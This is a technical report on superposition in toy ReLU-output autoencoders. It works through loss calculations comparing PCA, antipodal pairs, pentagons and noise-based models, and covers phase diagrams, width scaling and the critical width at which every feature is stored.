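- output 1 = 0.84 x_1 + 0.18 x_2
- output 2 = 0.73 x_1 + 0.16 x_2

The hidden unit holds mostly feature 1, and the decoder uses it to predict feature 2. Feature 1 therefore has a large effect on output 2, while feature 2 has a small effect on output 1. In a tied network, both effects equal W_1 · W_2, so they can't differ. The best untied network has a loss of about 0.31. The best tied one, with W near (0.77, 0.59), has a loss of about 0.46, while the ordinary PCA weights (0.707, 0.707) give 0.5. The best tied W doesn't have length 1, so W^T W isn't a projection.

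The statement that a linear autoencoder learns PCA therefore needs qualification. The tied network learns PCA on the original data when importances are equal, and on the data scaled by importance when features are uncorrelated. If importances differ and features are correlated, an untied network can still learn PCA on the scaled data, but a tied one generally can't.

Statisticians have long used PCA with weights on the variables. Holmes (2008), in *Multivariate data analysis*, describes a French tradition from the 1970s that treats these weights as a change in geometry. The principal axes are still at right angles, but only if the weights are used to measure the angles.

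### When all features are equal

If features are uncorrelated and have the same variance and importance, every projection onto m dimensions is optimal, as noted earlier, including projections in which the features overlap. With two features and one hidden unit, the possibilities are easy to check:

| W | Feature-benefit term | Interference term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): keep feature 1, drop feature 2 | 1 | 0 | σ² |
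| (0.707, −0.707): mix the two with opposite signs | 0.5 | 0.5 | σ² |
| (1, −1): store both at full strength | 0 | 2 | 2σ² |
| (0, 0): store nothing | 2 | 0 | 2σ² |

Any W of length 1 gives the same loss as the first two rows. For instance, with W = (0.8, 0.6), the terms are about 0.54 and 0.46, which add up to 1. Interference and a weaker copy of the first feature cancel out the gain from storing some of the second.

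The same trade-off holds for any number of features. When W^T W is a projection, the network recovers a fraction ‖W_i‖² of the variance of feature i, and these fractions add up to m. With twenty features and five hidden units, it can recover five features completely or a quarter of the variance of all twenty. In the second case, the feature-benefit term is 11.25 and the interference term is 3.75, for a total of 15, the same as in the first case. A linear network can therefore represent features with overlap, but this doesn't lower the loss when the features are uncorrelated. It can help when they are correlated, a case that *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) calls "linear superposition".

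Elhage and colleagues found the same tie in ReLU-output networks trained on dense data with equally important features. Because these networks represented arbitrary directions instead of individual features, the researchers counted stored features across all levels of sparsity by adding up the squared norms, a total that is the same whichever directions a network represents. In a finite dataset, small chance correlations are enough to break the tie, but the resulting principal directions are usually also mixtures of features.

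If p is small and only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the network with the equal mixture in the table outputs about 0.5 for feature 1 and about −0.5 for feature 2. No toy feature is ever negative, so the second output must be wrong, but a linear decoder cannot set it to zero without also changing its outputs on other inputs.

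## How a ReLU on the output escapes the subspace

A linear decoder confines every reconstruction to a single affine subspace of at most m dimensions, whatever the encoder does. A ReLU after the decoder sets negative coordinates to zero, which folds that subspace. The folded surface still has at most m dimensions, but it can run along more than m of the coordinate axes. Inputs with a single active feature lie on those axes, and when features are rare enough, most nonzero inputs have only one active feature.

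### From a line to an L

With two features and one hidden unit, each input is a point in the unit square, and a linear decoder can only return points on one line. According to *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a notebook on this case, escaping this limit requires sparse, non-negative features and a ReLU.

Let W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The encoder computes h = x_1 − x_2, and a linear decoder outputs (h, −h). These outputs form a line that slopes down through the origin and touches the unit square only at the corner (0, 0), so nearly all of them have a negative coordinate, which no input has. With the ReLU, the outputs become

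(ReLU(h), ReLU(−h)).

If h is positive, this is the point (h, 0) on the first axis, and if h is negative, it is a point on the second axis. The ReLU therefore folds the line into an L that runs along both axes.

The network now reproduces any input on either axis. For example, it compresses (0.7, 0) to h = 0.7 and (0, 0.4) to h = −0.4. The sign of h shows which feature is active, and its magnitude gives that feature's value.

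Inputs with both features active lie off the L, so the network gets them wrong. It compresses (0.7, 0.4), (1, 0.7) and (0.3, 0) all to 0.3, and returns (0.3, 0) for each. The ReLU adds no information to h; it only moves the decoder's outputs to where most of the data are. Among inputs that aren't all zeros, the share with exactly one active feature is two thirds at p = 0.5, 95% at p = 0.1 and 99.5% at p = 0.01. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies the limit as p approaches 0, in which every input is a random point on a randomly chosen axis. The network reconstructs two-feature data of that kind without error.

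### How many axes the sheet can follow

With more hidden units, each output is positive on one side of a boundary in hidden space and zero on the other. The possible outputs form a sheet that is flat between these boundaries and folds at each one. If the network stores its features as m antipodal pairs, with each pair at right angles to the others, the sheet contains 2m axes.

A network with tied weights and m hidden dimensions can reconstruct at most 2m features exactly, even when only one is active at a time. To return a lone feature correctly at every value from 0 to 1, the network needs a representation vector of length 1 and a bias of zero for that feature. To keep the other outputs at zero, it needs W_i · W_j to be zero or negative for every pair of different features, so their vectors must be at least 90 degrees apart. At most 2m vectors in m dimensions can satisfy this.

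Separate encoder and decoder weights remove this limit. The evidence comes from research on matrix approximation, where the SVD is the benchmark. *Accelerated Algorithms for Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition with the ReLU function* (2023) describes a method that looks for a low-rank matrix that is close to the original once its negative entries are set to zero. Applying a ReLU to a low-rank matrix can produce a full-rank one. The standard example, due to Saul, is the n-by-n identity matrix. A linear method needs rank n to reproduce it exactly, but with a ReLU, rank 3 is enough for any n.

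Each column of the identity matrix is an input with one fully active feature, so the example translates into a network with three hidden units. Two of the units hold the feature's direction, with all n directions spaced evenly around a circle, and the third holds the feature's value. For each output, the decoder takes the hidden vector's component in that feature's direction and subtracts a multiple of the third unit, just large enough to bring the outputs for all inactive features to zero or below. What remains for the active feature is small, so the decoder scales it up, by a factor of about 500 when there are 100 features. This reproduces any input with one active feature, whatever its value, but it works poorly when several features are active. With 100 features, two that are active together usually both get an output of zero.

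There is some evidence that using a ReLU to leave the subspace helps on real data. *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonlinear Matrix Decompositions* (2025) cites experiments in which a ReLU method compressed sparse images substantially better than the SVD. However, that method has no encoder and can use the best hidden values for each image separately. The results therefore show what a ReLU decoder can represent, and an autoencoder with a linear encoder may not do as well.

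### Clipping never hurts if the targets are non-negative

We can see from the geometry how a ReLU on the output could help. We can also show that adding one can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the toy data.

Let t be the correct value of an output, with t ≥ 0, and let z be the output before the ReLU. If z is zero or positive, the ReLU changes nothing. If z is negative, the ReLU replaces it with 0, and the squared error falls from (t − z)² to t². The reduction is

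z² + 2t|z|,

which is always positive. For example, if the target is 0.2 and the linear output is −0.3, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.04.

Adding a ReLU to the output of the best linear network, without changing W or b, makes no output worse on any input, so the average loss cannot rise. Retraining the weights may lower it further. The best ReLU-output network therefore has a loss no higher than that of the best linear network, whose loss on the toy data is the PCA loss. This is true at any level of sparsity. It is also true when features are correlated or differ in importance, since importance only multiplies each squared error by a positive constant.

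The ReLU has no effect on a network that keeps m features intact and outputs the average for the others, because that network's outputs are never negative. To gain much from the ReLU, the network needs different weights.

The argument fails for signed data. If the target and the linear output are both −0.5, clipping the output to zero raises the squared error from 0 to 0.25. For a feature distributed symmetrically around zero with variance v, negative values contribute v/2 to the mean square. A ReLU output does best on those values by staying at zero, so its mean squared error is at least v/2. With n such features, any ReLU-output network has a loss of at least nv/2. If the features are uncorrelated, PCA has a loss of (n − m)v, which is lower whenever m is more than half of n.

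For the same reason, the comparison must use the original features, not the centered ones that simplified the PCA proof. Subtracting the average gives a non-negative feature some negative values. In a linear network the bias can undo this shift, but a ReLU on the output can't produce the negative values. *Accelerated Algorithms for Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition with the ReLU function* accordingly restricts its method to non-negative matrices. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) uses data that are symmetric around zero. It drops the bias and replaces the ReLU with an odd power, which preserves signs.

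### The two-feature calculation

With two equally important features and one hidden unit, the losses have simple formulas, so this is the easiest case for seeing how much the ReLU can reduce the loss.

PCA keeps one feature and outputs the average, p/2, for the other. Its loss is the variance of the feature it drops:

p/3 − p²/4.

To analyze the antipodal pair, W = (1, −1) with b = 0, we can group the inputs by how many features are active, as Elhage and colleagues do for the ReLU-output network.

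- With probability (1 − p)², neither feature is active. Both outputs are zero, which is correct.
- With probability 2p(1 − p), exactly one is active. The input lies on the L, so the copy is again exact.
- With probability p², both are active, and only these inputs add to the loss.

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are both active and x_1 is larger. The first output is x_1 − x_2 and the second is 0, so each is too low by x_2. The squared error is therefore 2(x_2)². For the input (0.7, 0.4), that is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32.

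The average square of the smaller value comes from its distribution. Two independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 both exceed t with probability (1 − t)², so the smaller one has density 2(1 − t). Integrating t² × 2(1 − t) from 0 to 1 gives 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The loss of the antipodal pair is therefore p² × 2 × 1/6, or

p²/3.

The two losses are equal when p/3 − p²/4 = p²/3, which gives p = 4/7, or about 0.57. PCA is better above this value and the antipodal pair is better below it.

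| p | PCA | Antipodal pair with ReLU | Same weights without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 | 0.2083 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.0617 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.0066 |

The antipodal pair's loss is only 20% lower than PCA's at p = 0.5, but it is about a ninth of PCA's at p = 0.1 and about a hundredth at p = 0.01.

The last column is the linear network's loss for W = (1, −1). As shown earlier, this loss is twice the variance, so it is twice the PCA loss at every p. Each output is its own feature minus the other feature.

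In the top row, the same weights do better without the ReLU because the two columns use different biases, zero with the ReLU and p/2 without it. If both used zero, removing the ReLU at p = 1 would raise the loss from 0.333 to 0.667, which is consistent with the clipping argument.

For small p, PCA's loss is close to p/3 and the antipodal pair's is p²/3. A network that drops a feature makes a large error whenever that feature is active, which has probability p. A ReLU-output network that stores both features as an antipodal pair makes an error only when both are active, which has probability p². In the linear network, making features rarer reduced the benefit of storing a feature and the error from interference by the same factor. With the ReLU, the error from interference falls faster than the benefit, so sharing the dimension always gives a lower loss once the features are sparse enough.

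This is what Elhage and colleagues mean when they call negative interference "free" if only one feature is active. Positive interference still causes error, because the ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. If the representation vectors pointed the same way, with W = (1, 1), an input of (0.7, 0) would be reconstructed as (0.7, 0.7).

### What the threshold of 4/7 leaves out

The figure of 4/7 comes from comparing two fixed solutions. Training can also change the lengths and angles of the network's representation vectors and its bias, and each of these changes shifts the comparison.

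Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, let the weights vary. He calculated the exact loss for two equally important features and one hidden unit in a network without a bias, and found two kinds of minimum. One is antipodal, with weights (w, −w) slightly longer than 1. In terms of p, the squared length is

w² = (8 − 5p) / (8 − 6p),

which is 1.1 at p = 0.5 and approaches 1 as p falls. The extra length helps because the larger of two active values otherwise comes back too small.

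At the other minimum, both weights equal 0.707, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each one. Its loss is p/3 − p²/4, exactly the same as PCA's. This solution matters only because the network has no bias. A network that keeps a single feature therefore has to output 0 for the other, and has a loss of p/3. The average of the two features already has the right mean, so it doesn't need a bias.

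With the weights free, the losses of the two minima cross at p ≈ 0.582, slightly above 4/7. Both remain local minima on either side of the crossing, so training that starts near the worse one can stay there.

With the bias restored, a ReLU network can do slightly better than PCA on dense data with two equally important features, although Elhage and colleagues found that their ReLU-output networks matched the linear one at p = 1. In a linear network, every W of length 1 gives the same loss as PCA, 0.0833. One such W is (0.8, −0.6), for which the best biases on dense data are 0.42 and 0.56. For the input (0, 1), the first output is −0.48 + 0.42 = −0.06, and the ReLU corrects it to 0. The first output is negative for about 0.6% of inputs, and clipping it lowers the average loss by roughly 0.00001.

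A difference of one part in 9,000 is too small to see on a plot of trained networks and has no practical importance, but it rules out a general theorem that a ReLU-output network's best solution on dense data is PCA. The same weights, with their biases scaled by p, also beat PCA at every smaller p. This construction relies on the linear network having several equally good solutions. That is no longer true when importances differ, so the construction doesn't settle whether PCA is best in that case. The two networks agree closely on dense data when trained, but nobody has derived this agreement from the loss.

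### Phase diagrams for one extra feature

The features need not be equally important. Elhage and colleagues mapped what happens when importance and sparsity vary together in the same network, which has two features and one hidden unit. The first feature has importance 1. One axis of their diagram varies the importance of the second, which they call the extra feature, from 0.1 to 10. The other axis varies the probability that each feature is active, from 1 down to 0.01.

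At each point of the diagram, "Toy Models of Superposition" trains ten networks, discards the one with the highest loss and averages the rest. It then records whether the network did not learn the extra feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the only dimension. A second, theoretical diagram compares the losses of three fixed solutions, W = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and W = (1, −1), and marks the one with the lowest loss at each point.

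The two-feature calculation extends easily to this setting. Let the extra feature have importance I. When both features are active, each output of the antipodal pair has an average squared error of 1/6, so the pair's loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping the extra feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4) if the bias supplies its average. For I up to 1, the antipodal pair is therefore better when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

At I = 1 this gives 4/7 again. At I = 0.5 the threshold is 0.44, and at I = 0.1 it is 0.16. If the extra feature is the more important one, the alternative is to drop the first feature instead, and the thresholds are symmetric: 0.44 at I = 2 and 0.16 at I = 10. Superposition therefore wins over the widest range of p when the features matter equally. When their importances are very different, the features must be much sparser, because sharing causes errors on the important feature in order to store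 one that matters little. At p = 0.01, the antipodal pair wins across the whole range of importances that Elhage and colleagues tested.

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the change between solutions a phase change, meaning a discontinuous change rather than the stricter physics sense, which requires an infinitely large system. In the theoretical model, the change is first-order. The best loss is the lowest of several smooth curves, and it has a kink where two of them cross. With equal importances, the slope of the best loss with respect to p drops from 8/21 to 1/21 as p rises through 4/7, and the best weights jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0) or (0, 1).

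A second experiment used three features and two hidden units. Two ordinary features have importance 1, and the extra one again varies. The theoretical diagram compares four solutions, whose losses follow from the same two formulas:

| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Drop one ordinary feature | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Pair the extra feature with an ordinary one | (1 + I)p²/6 |
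| Pair the two ordinary features; the extra one has its own dimension | p²/3 |

If the extra feature is less important than the others, the comparison is the same as with two features, so the network drops it on dense data and pairs it with an ordinary feature below the threshold. If it is more important, it has its own dimension at every level of sparsity. The network then drops one of the ordinary features when p is above 4/7 and has them share a dimension when p is below it. With only one hidden unit, the network had to either make an important feature share that unit or drop the other feature. With two, it can put the least important features together, which fits the order in which features entered superposition in the twenty-feature experiment.

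Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth solution, in which the three representation vectors form a triangle. With equal importances, vectors of length 1 and no bias, the triangle's loss is about 0.375p² when p is small, compared with 0.333p² for the solution with a pair and a dedicated dimension. Omitting the triangle therefore makes little difference to the sparse part of the diagram, at least for solutions this simple.

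### How well the diagrams match trained networks

The trained networks have the same broad regions as the theory, but with less distinct borders. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without a bias and found that part of the blurring is real. Near the point where the three regions meet, the best weights can move smoothly from one solution toward another as sparsity changes, so some borders that look sharp in the theoretical diagram are gradual when the weights are free. He also found the solution with two equal weights of about 0.707, which appears when both features are important and not very sparse. He called this a "confused feature" regime. The switch between that solution and the antipodal pair appears to be discontinuous, which agrees with Gerraty's later calculation.

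Local minima are a separate source of noise. McGrath found that a much smaller range of starting weights sometimes leads to the best solution than to a worse one, particularly near a transition. Discarding one network in ten would not remove this effect if several of the ten converged to the worse solution.

*Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization*, an independent replication, found similar noise, and its trained diagram only roughly matches the one calculated from fixed solutions. Its network has no bias, and its loss includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. With a weak penalty, the network stores both features when they are sparse and similar in importance, as in the original. A stronger penalty shrinks the region of the diagram where both are stored, because the antipodal weights (1, −1) have twice the squared length of (1, 0). On very sparse data with a strong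 penalty, the network stores nothing, because the gain from storing a feature falls roughly in proportion to p while the penalty stays the same.

The missing bias also moves the borders. Dropping a feature adds p/3 to the loss without a bias, compared with p/3 − p²/4 with one. So without a bias, when importances are equal, the antipodal pair has a lower loss than keeping a single feature at every p below 1. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replicated both of the original diagrams and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions.

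## Storing many features: interference, bias and width

An antipodal pair makes no error unless both of its features are active, but pairs can hold at most two features per hidden unit. To store more than that, a tied network has to place some representation vectors less than 90 degrees apart. Features whose vectors are this close partly activate each other's outputs, and the ReLU alone does not remove this interference because it is positive. A negative bias can remove some of it, but also removes weak activations of the features themselves.

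### The loss when one feature is active

Elhage and colleagues analyze the ReLU-output network by sorting inputs according to how many features are active. If every feature has activation probability p, the loss is

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n.

L_0 is the loss on an input of all zeros. L_1 adds up the average losses for inputs where only feature 1 is active, only feature 2 is active, and so on. L_2 does the same for every pair of features. With five features and p = 0.01, about 4.8% of inputs have one active feature and only 0.1% have more, so L_1 dominates.

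L_0 is the sum of I_i ReLU(b_i)², which penalizes positive biases and nothing else. The one-active term is

L_1 = Σ I_i × average of (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² + Σ over i ≠ j of I_j × average of ReLU((W_i · W_j) x_i + b_j)²,

where each average runs over values of x_i between 0 and 1. The two sums correspond to feature benefit and interference in the linear network, but here an overlap adds to the loss only if it pushes an output above zero.

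If b_j is zero or negative, a negative overlap therefore produces no false output. A negative bias also acts as a threshold that blocks small positive interference. A positive overlap of 0.3 produces a false output of up to 0.3 when b_j = 0, up to 0.2 when b_j = −0.1, and none when b_j = −0.3.

The same threshold applies to the feature's own signal. The output for feature i stays at zero until x_i exceeds −b_i/‖W_i‖², so the network erases weak activations. Above that point the output is still too low, unless the network makes the representation vector longer to compensate. A fully active feature comes back at exactly 1 if

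‖W_i‖² = 1 − b_i.

With a negative bias, the vector has to be longer than 1 to compensate. Longer vectors also overlap more, which calls for a more negative bias. Elhage and colleagues give the length as 1/(1 − b_i), but this is less than 1 when b_i is negative, so their formula doesn't fit the network as they define it.

### The pentagon

An example with five features and two hidden dimensions shows how these effects balance. Suppose the features are equally important, exactly one is active in each input, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Dropped features have a bias of zero, so inputs whose active feature is dropped have an average squared error of 1/3.

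A network that keeps two features at right angles, as PCA would, fails to reconstruct three inputs in five, so its average error is 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.2. If the network instead stores four features as two antipodal pairs, it fails on one input in five, and the average error drops to 1/5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0667.

A pentagon stores all five features as unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart. Each vector has an overlap of 0.309 with each of its two neighbors and −0.809 with each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, but a feature with value x still produces a false output of 0.309x for each neighbor. The average error is 2 × 0.309² × 1/3 = 0.0637, slightly less than with two pairs, which lose one feature completely.

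A bias changes the comparison. Let each vector have a squared length of 1.447 and each output a bias of −0.447. The overlap between neighbors is now 1.447 × 0.309 = 0.447, so the bias cancels it even when a feature is fully active. The active feature's own output is

ReLU(1.447x − 0.447).

This returns 1 for x = 1, but only 0.28 for x = 0.5 and 0 for any value below 0.309. The average error is 0.0318, half that of the plain pentagon.

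Letting some interference through gives a lower loss than removing all of it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* derives an exact formula for the loss on inputs with one active feature. It gives the best squared length for a regular pentagon as 1.370 and the best bias as −0.282. With these values, interference gets through when a feature's value is above about 0.67, but it never exceeds 0.141. In exchange, the network erases only values below 0.206. Its average error is 0.0158.

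| What the network stores | Error on the active feature | Error from interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles | 0.2000 | 0 | 0.2000 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one feature dropped | 0.0667 | 0 | 0.0667 |
| Pentagon, length 1, no bias | 0 | 0.0637 | 0.0637 |
| Pentagon, bias removes all interference | 0.0318 | 0 | 0.0318 |
| Pentagon, best length and bias | 0.0114 | 0.0044 | 0.0158 |

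For six features in two dimensions, the same paper gives a loss of 0.0482 for a hexagon, 0.0687 for a pentagon with one feature dropped, and 0.111 for two antipodal pairs with two features dropped. So if only one feature is ever active, storing the sixth still lowers the loss. Elhage and colleagues remark that their networks do not store six independent features as a hexagon. This is probably because their data include inputs with several active features.

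A network with a crowded arrangement can reconstruct such inputs badly. In the plain pentagon, if two features that are not neighbors are both fully active, each reduces the other's output to 0.19, and the inactive feature between them gets an output of 0.62. With two antipodal pairs, the network reconstructs any two active features from different pairs exactly. This is why the pentagon needs sparser data than the pairs, and why the five-feature network described at the start of the report stored features in pairs at 80% sparsity and in a pentagon at 90%.

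The pentagon also persists when the features are somewhat unequal. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features at p = 0.05, then varied the activation probability of one of them. The other four vectors moved away from that feature's vector when the feature was more frequent and closer to it when the feature was rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched abruptly to two antipodal pairs and dropped the rare feature. The losses of the two arrangements cross at that point, as the losses of PCA and the antipodal pair did in the two-feature case.

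### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained larger networks, with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden units, at many levels of sparsity. Within each network, all features had the same importance and activation probability. They counted the stored features by summing the squared lengths of the features' weight vectors, then divided m by this sum to get the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature.

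As the data became sparser, this number fell unevenly, staying near 1 for a while and then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. At 1/2, the network stored its features in antipodal pairs. The total number of features made little difference as long as it was much larger than m, and doubling the hidden units doubled the number of stored features.

An average can hide differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also defined a dimensionality for each one:

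D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ over all j of (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a direction to itself has D_i = 1. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, each feature has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Across the trained networks, these values clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a geometric shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Positive overlaps |
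|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | None |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | None |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

A square antiprism is a box with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. Positive overlaps appear exactly when the number of features exceeds twice the number of dimensions, as the 90-degree limit requires.

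The triangle and the tetrahedron are the mildest form of superposition. They store one more feature than they have dimensions, and they lose only the direction in which all their features increase together, which seldom happens when features are sparse.

L_1 explains why regular shapes appear. If all stored features have vectors of length 1, equal importance and no bias, the feature-benefit sum is constant. That leaves only the interference sum to minimize, and it is smallest when the vectors are spread apart on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons would arrange themselves on a sphere. Several of the shapes they found are known solutions to that problem.

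Larger arrangements break up into smaller ones at right angles to each other. For example, five electrons on an ordinary sphere form two pyramids joined at a triangular base. In the trained networks, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle of three features with D_i = 2/3 each and, perpendicular to it, an antipodal pair with D_i = 1/2 each. These values add up to the three available dimensions (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3), whereas an equal split would give each feature 3/5. Features in different groups cannot interfere, which limits how many errors can add up on one output when several features are active.

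Elhage and colleagues found parts of this picture "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Their caution seems right, because the regular shapes depend on the toy model's features being independent and interchangeable. Even one feature with a different frequency distorts a pentagon. The shapes also depend on each feature overlapping with only a few others, which stops being true in wide networks with many active features.

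### Interference as noise

An input can have many active features even when each feature is rare. In the main experiment of Guo and colleagues, each of 10,000 features has p = 0.005, so an input has 50 active features on average. Inputs with exactly one active feature practically never occur, so L_1 has no noticeable weight in the loss.

For this case, Cowsik and colleagues found a simpler description. They trained the network with separate encoder and decoder matrices on equally important features with the same p. Write a for the weight that connects a feature to its own output. Each output is then

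ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b),

where ν_i collects the interference from all the other features. The input completely determines ν_i, but output i depends only on the sum x_i + ν_i, so there is no way to separate the two parts. If many small terms contribute to ν_i and none of them dominates, it behaves like a random draw from a Gaussian distribution.

Larger trained networks fit this description more closely. With 512 features and p = 0.045, the values of a were all close to 1.29 and the biases all close to −0.18, the same kind of adjustment as in the pentagon. With 8,192 features, the noise had nearly the same variance on every output.

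Because all features are alike, the average loss per feature splits into two parts:

(1 − p) L_off + p L_on.

L_off is the average error when the feature is inactive, caused by noise that gets past the threshold. L_on is the average error when the feature is active, caused by noise and by the distortion the threshold introduces. Most features are inactive most of the time, so without a threshold L_off would dominate the total error. A negative bias creates this threshold and removes nearly all of L_off.

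The bound for linear maps in an earlier section implies that the variance of the noise ν_i is at least (n/m − 1) times the variance of a feature. The map reaches this minimum if it is a multiple of a projection and treats all features alike. With equal features, a linear network can use the same projection, which returns each feature at a fraction m/n of its strength. Multiplying the matrix by n/m restores full strength and enlarges the noise by the same factor. The larger noise would increase a linear network's error, but a ReLU network can discard most of it.

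With n = 10,000, m = 1,000, p = 0.005 and values between 0 and 1, the smallest possible noise has a standard deviation of about 0.12. By Guo and colleagues' approximation for wide networks, the best bias is about 2.4 standard deviations below zero, or −0.29. Roughly 90 of the 9,950 inactive features then have a small positive output. The loss per feature is about 0.0002, compared with 0.0015 for the best linear network and 0.0017 for a network that stores nothing. Active features account for nearly 90% of that 0.0002. Cowsik and colleagues likewise conclude that at high sparsity the main error is in estimating the values of active features, not in identifying which features are active. They also argue that other decoders that treat each output separately face the same noise.

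They also plotted the loss of both networks against m/n. The linear network's loss falls along a straight line, because each additional hidden unit saves the variance of one more feature. The ReLU network's loss drops steeply while m is still a small fraction of n, and more steeply the sparser the data. It stays below the linear network's loss until m is close to n. For small p, the two ends of the drop have simple approximations:

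- If m/n is much smaller than p, the loss per feature is about p/3, as if the network stored nothing.
- If m/n is much larger than p, the loss is proportional to p²n/m, apart from logarithmic factors.

Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix by hand instead of training one. They made a projection with equal diagonal entries from randomly selected rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to each other. After choosing only a and b numerically, they got essentially the same loss as trained networks. The hand-built matrix has an intricate pattern, like a Persian rug, that the trained matrices lack, but the pattern doesn't affect the loss because only the overall size of the interference matters. With hundreds of features or more, looking for meaningful structure in individual weights may therefore be a mistake.

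### Loss that falls in proportion to width

The squared coordinates of a unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two random unit vectors therefore also averages 1/m. If interference is the main source of error and its variance comes from summing these squared overlaps, doubling the width m halves the loss.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, compared this case, which they call strong superposition, with weak superposition, where the network leaves many features out. In the weak case, the loss closely matched the total frequency of the unlearned features, so how fast it fell with width m depended on how quickly frequencies decline from common features to rare ones. If the frequencies don't follow a power law (a fixed power of a feature's rank), the loss need not follow one either. In the strong case,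 hardly any loss came from unlearned features, and the remaining loss fell approximately as 1/m in their simulations.

Liu and colleagues then looked at language models with public weights. The toy model predicts that loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the width. Fitting 1/m^α to the part of these models' loss that depends on width gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width would divide that part by about 1.9. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the supporting evidence is narrow. Liu and colleagues treated tokens (words or pieces of words) as the features and measured overlaps in the language-model head, the final layer, which produces a score for each token. Those measurements fit the toy model, but they don't identify what controls the loss in the rest of the network. The survey suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds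 when width or feature statistics change. Until someone does this, the close match in exponents is a reason to take the explanation seriously but doesn't confirm it.

### The width needed to store every feature

The 1/m rule assumes that the network stores every feature. Guo and colleagues studied when this is true in tied networks with 10,000 features. Active features took values between 0 and 2, and the mean number of active features per input, E, was 50 in the main experiment.

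In narrow networks, some features had representation vectors with lengths near 1 and the rest had vectors with lengths near 0, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As m increased, more features had vectors with lengths near 1. Beyond a critical width, every feature had a vector of about the same length.

To count stored features, Guo and colleagues used the participation ratio

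r = (Σ ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ ‖W_i‖⁴.

If k vectors have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. As m increased, r rose continuously until it reached n at the critical width. It was larger than m on both sides of the transition, so even the networks that dropped features were using superposition. This is expected for small p, because a network with m features at right angles can always lower its loss by adding another feature opposite one of them, forming an antipodal pair.

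Why does a network drop some features and store others that are no different? Leaving out a feature costs its average square, which is 4p/3 for values between 0 and 2, and this cost doesn't depend on m. Storing it costs, in sufficiently wide networks, about

(2/3) p (E/m) ln(n/E).

The factor E/m is the interference noise, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks with width. The logarithm comes from the threshold that the bias sets. When inactive features far outnumber active ones, the bias has to suppress nearly all the noise, and the best threshold is about √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations. A higher threshold distorts active features more.

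The two costs are equal when m = ½ E ln(n/E). But storing one more feature also adds noise to the outputs for all the others, which doubles the width needed before storing everything becomes worthwhile. The critical width is then about

m* ≈ E ln(n/E).

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this is about 265 hidden units. The formula is an approximation for large E and still larger n, and the factor multiplying E ln(n/E) depends on how the feature values are distributed. Guo and colleagues found that the formula does not capture that dependence correctly. Its predicted growth with E and n/E was more accurate. After they rescaled the widths by E ln(n/E), the critical points from networks with different E lined up.

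| | Well below the critical width | Well above it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored features | More than m, but only a fraction of n | All n |
| Main source of loss | Dropped features | Interference |
| Effect of doubling E | Loss doubles | Loss rises almost fourfold |
| Effect of doubling m | Loss falls slightly | Loss halves |

The same approximation also accounts for a result in the smaller experiment with 400 features. Below the critical width, it puts the number of stored features at about m/(p ln(1/p)), which is proportional to m and independent of n, as Elhage and colleagues observed. It is only a rough guide to trained networks, where the ratio r/m peaks near the transition instead of staying constant.

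Features in real data probably differ in frequency. When Guo and colleagues let frequencies decline gradually as a power of rank, the network stored the most frequent features first, and the critical width rose because the rarest features were stored last. The total loss still fell for the same E. A frequent feature gets a larger share of the hidden space and overlaps less with others, so it receives less noise and needs less correction from its bias. Treating the vectors as random directions misses this effect, since random directions give every feature the same share.

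Guo and colleagues also note that modeling interference as Gaussian overstates how often unusually large interference passes the ReLU, and that their main results assume independent features. They cite a related result from outside the toy model, in which Sarkar and Deka (2026) trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that also scaled as E ln(n/E), the networks' loss stopped falling at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features.

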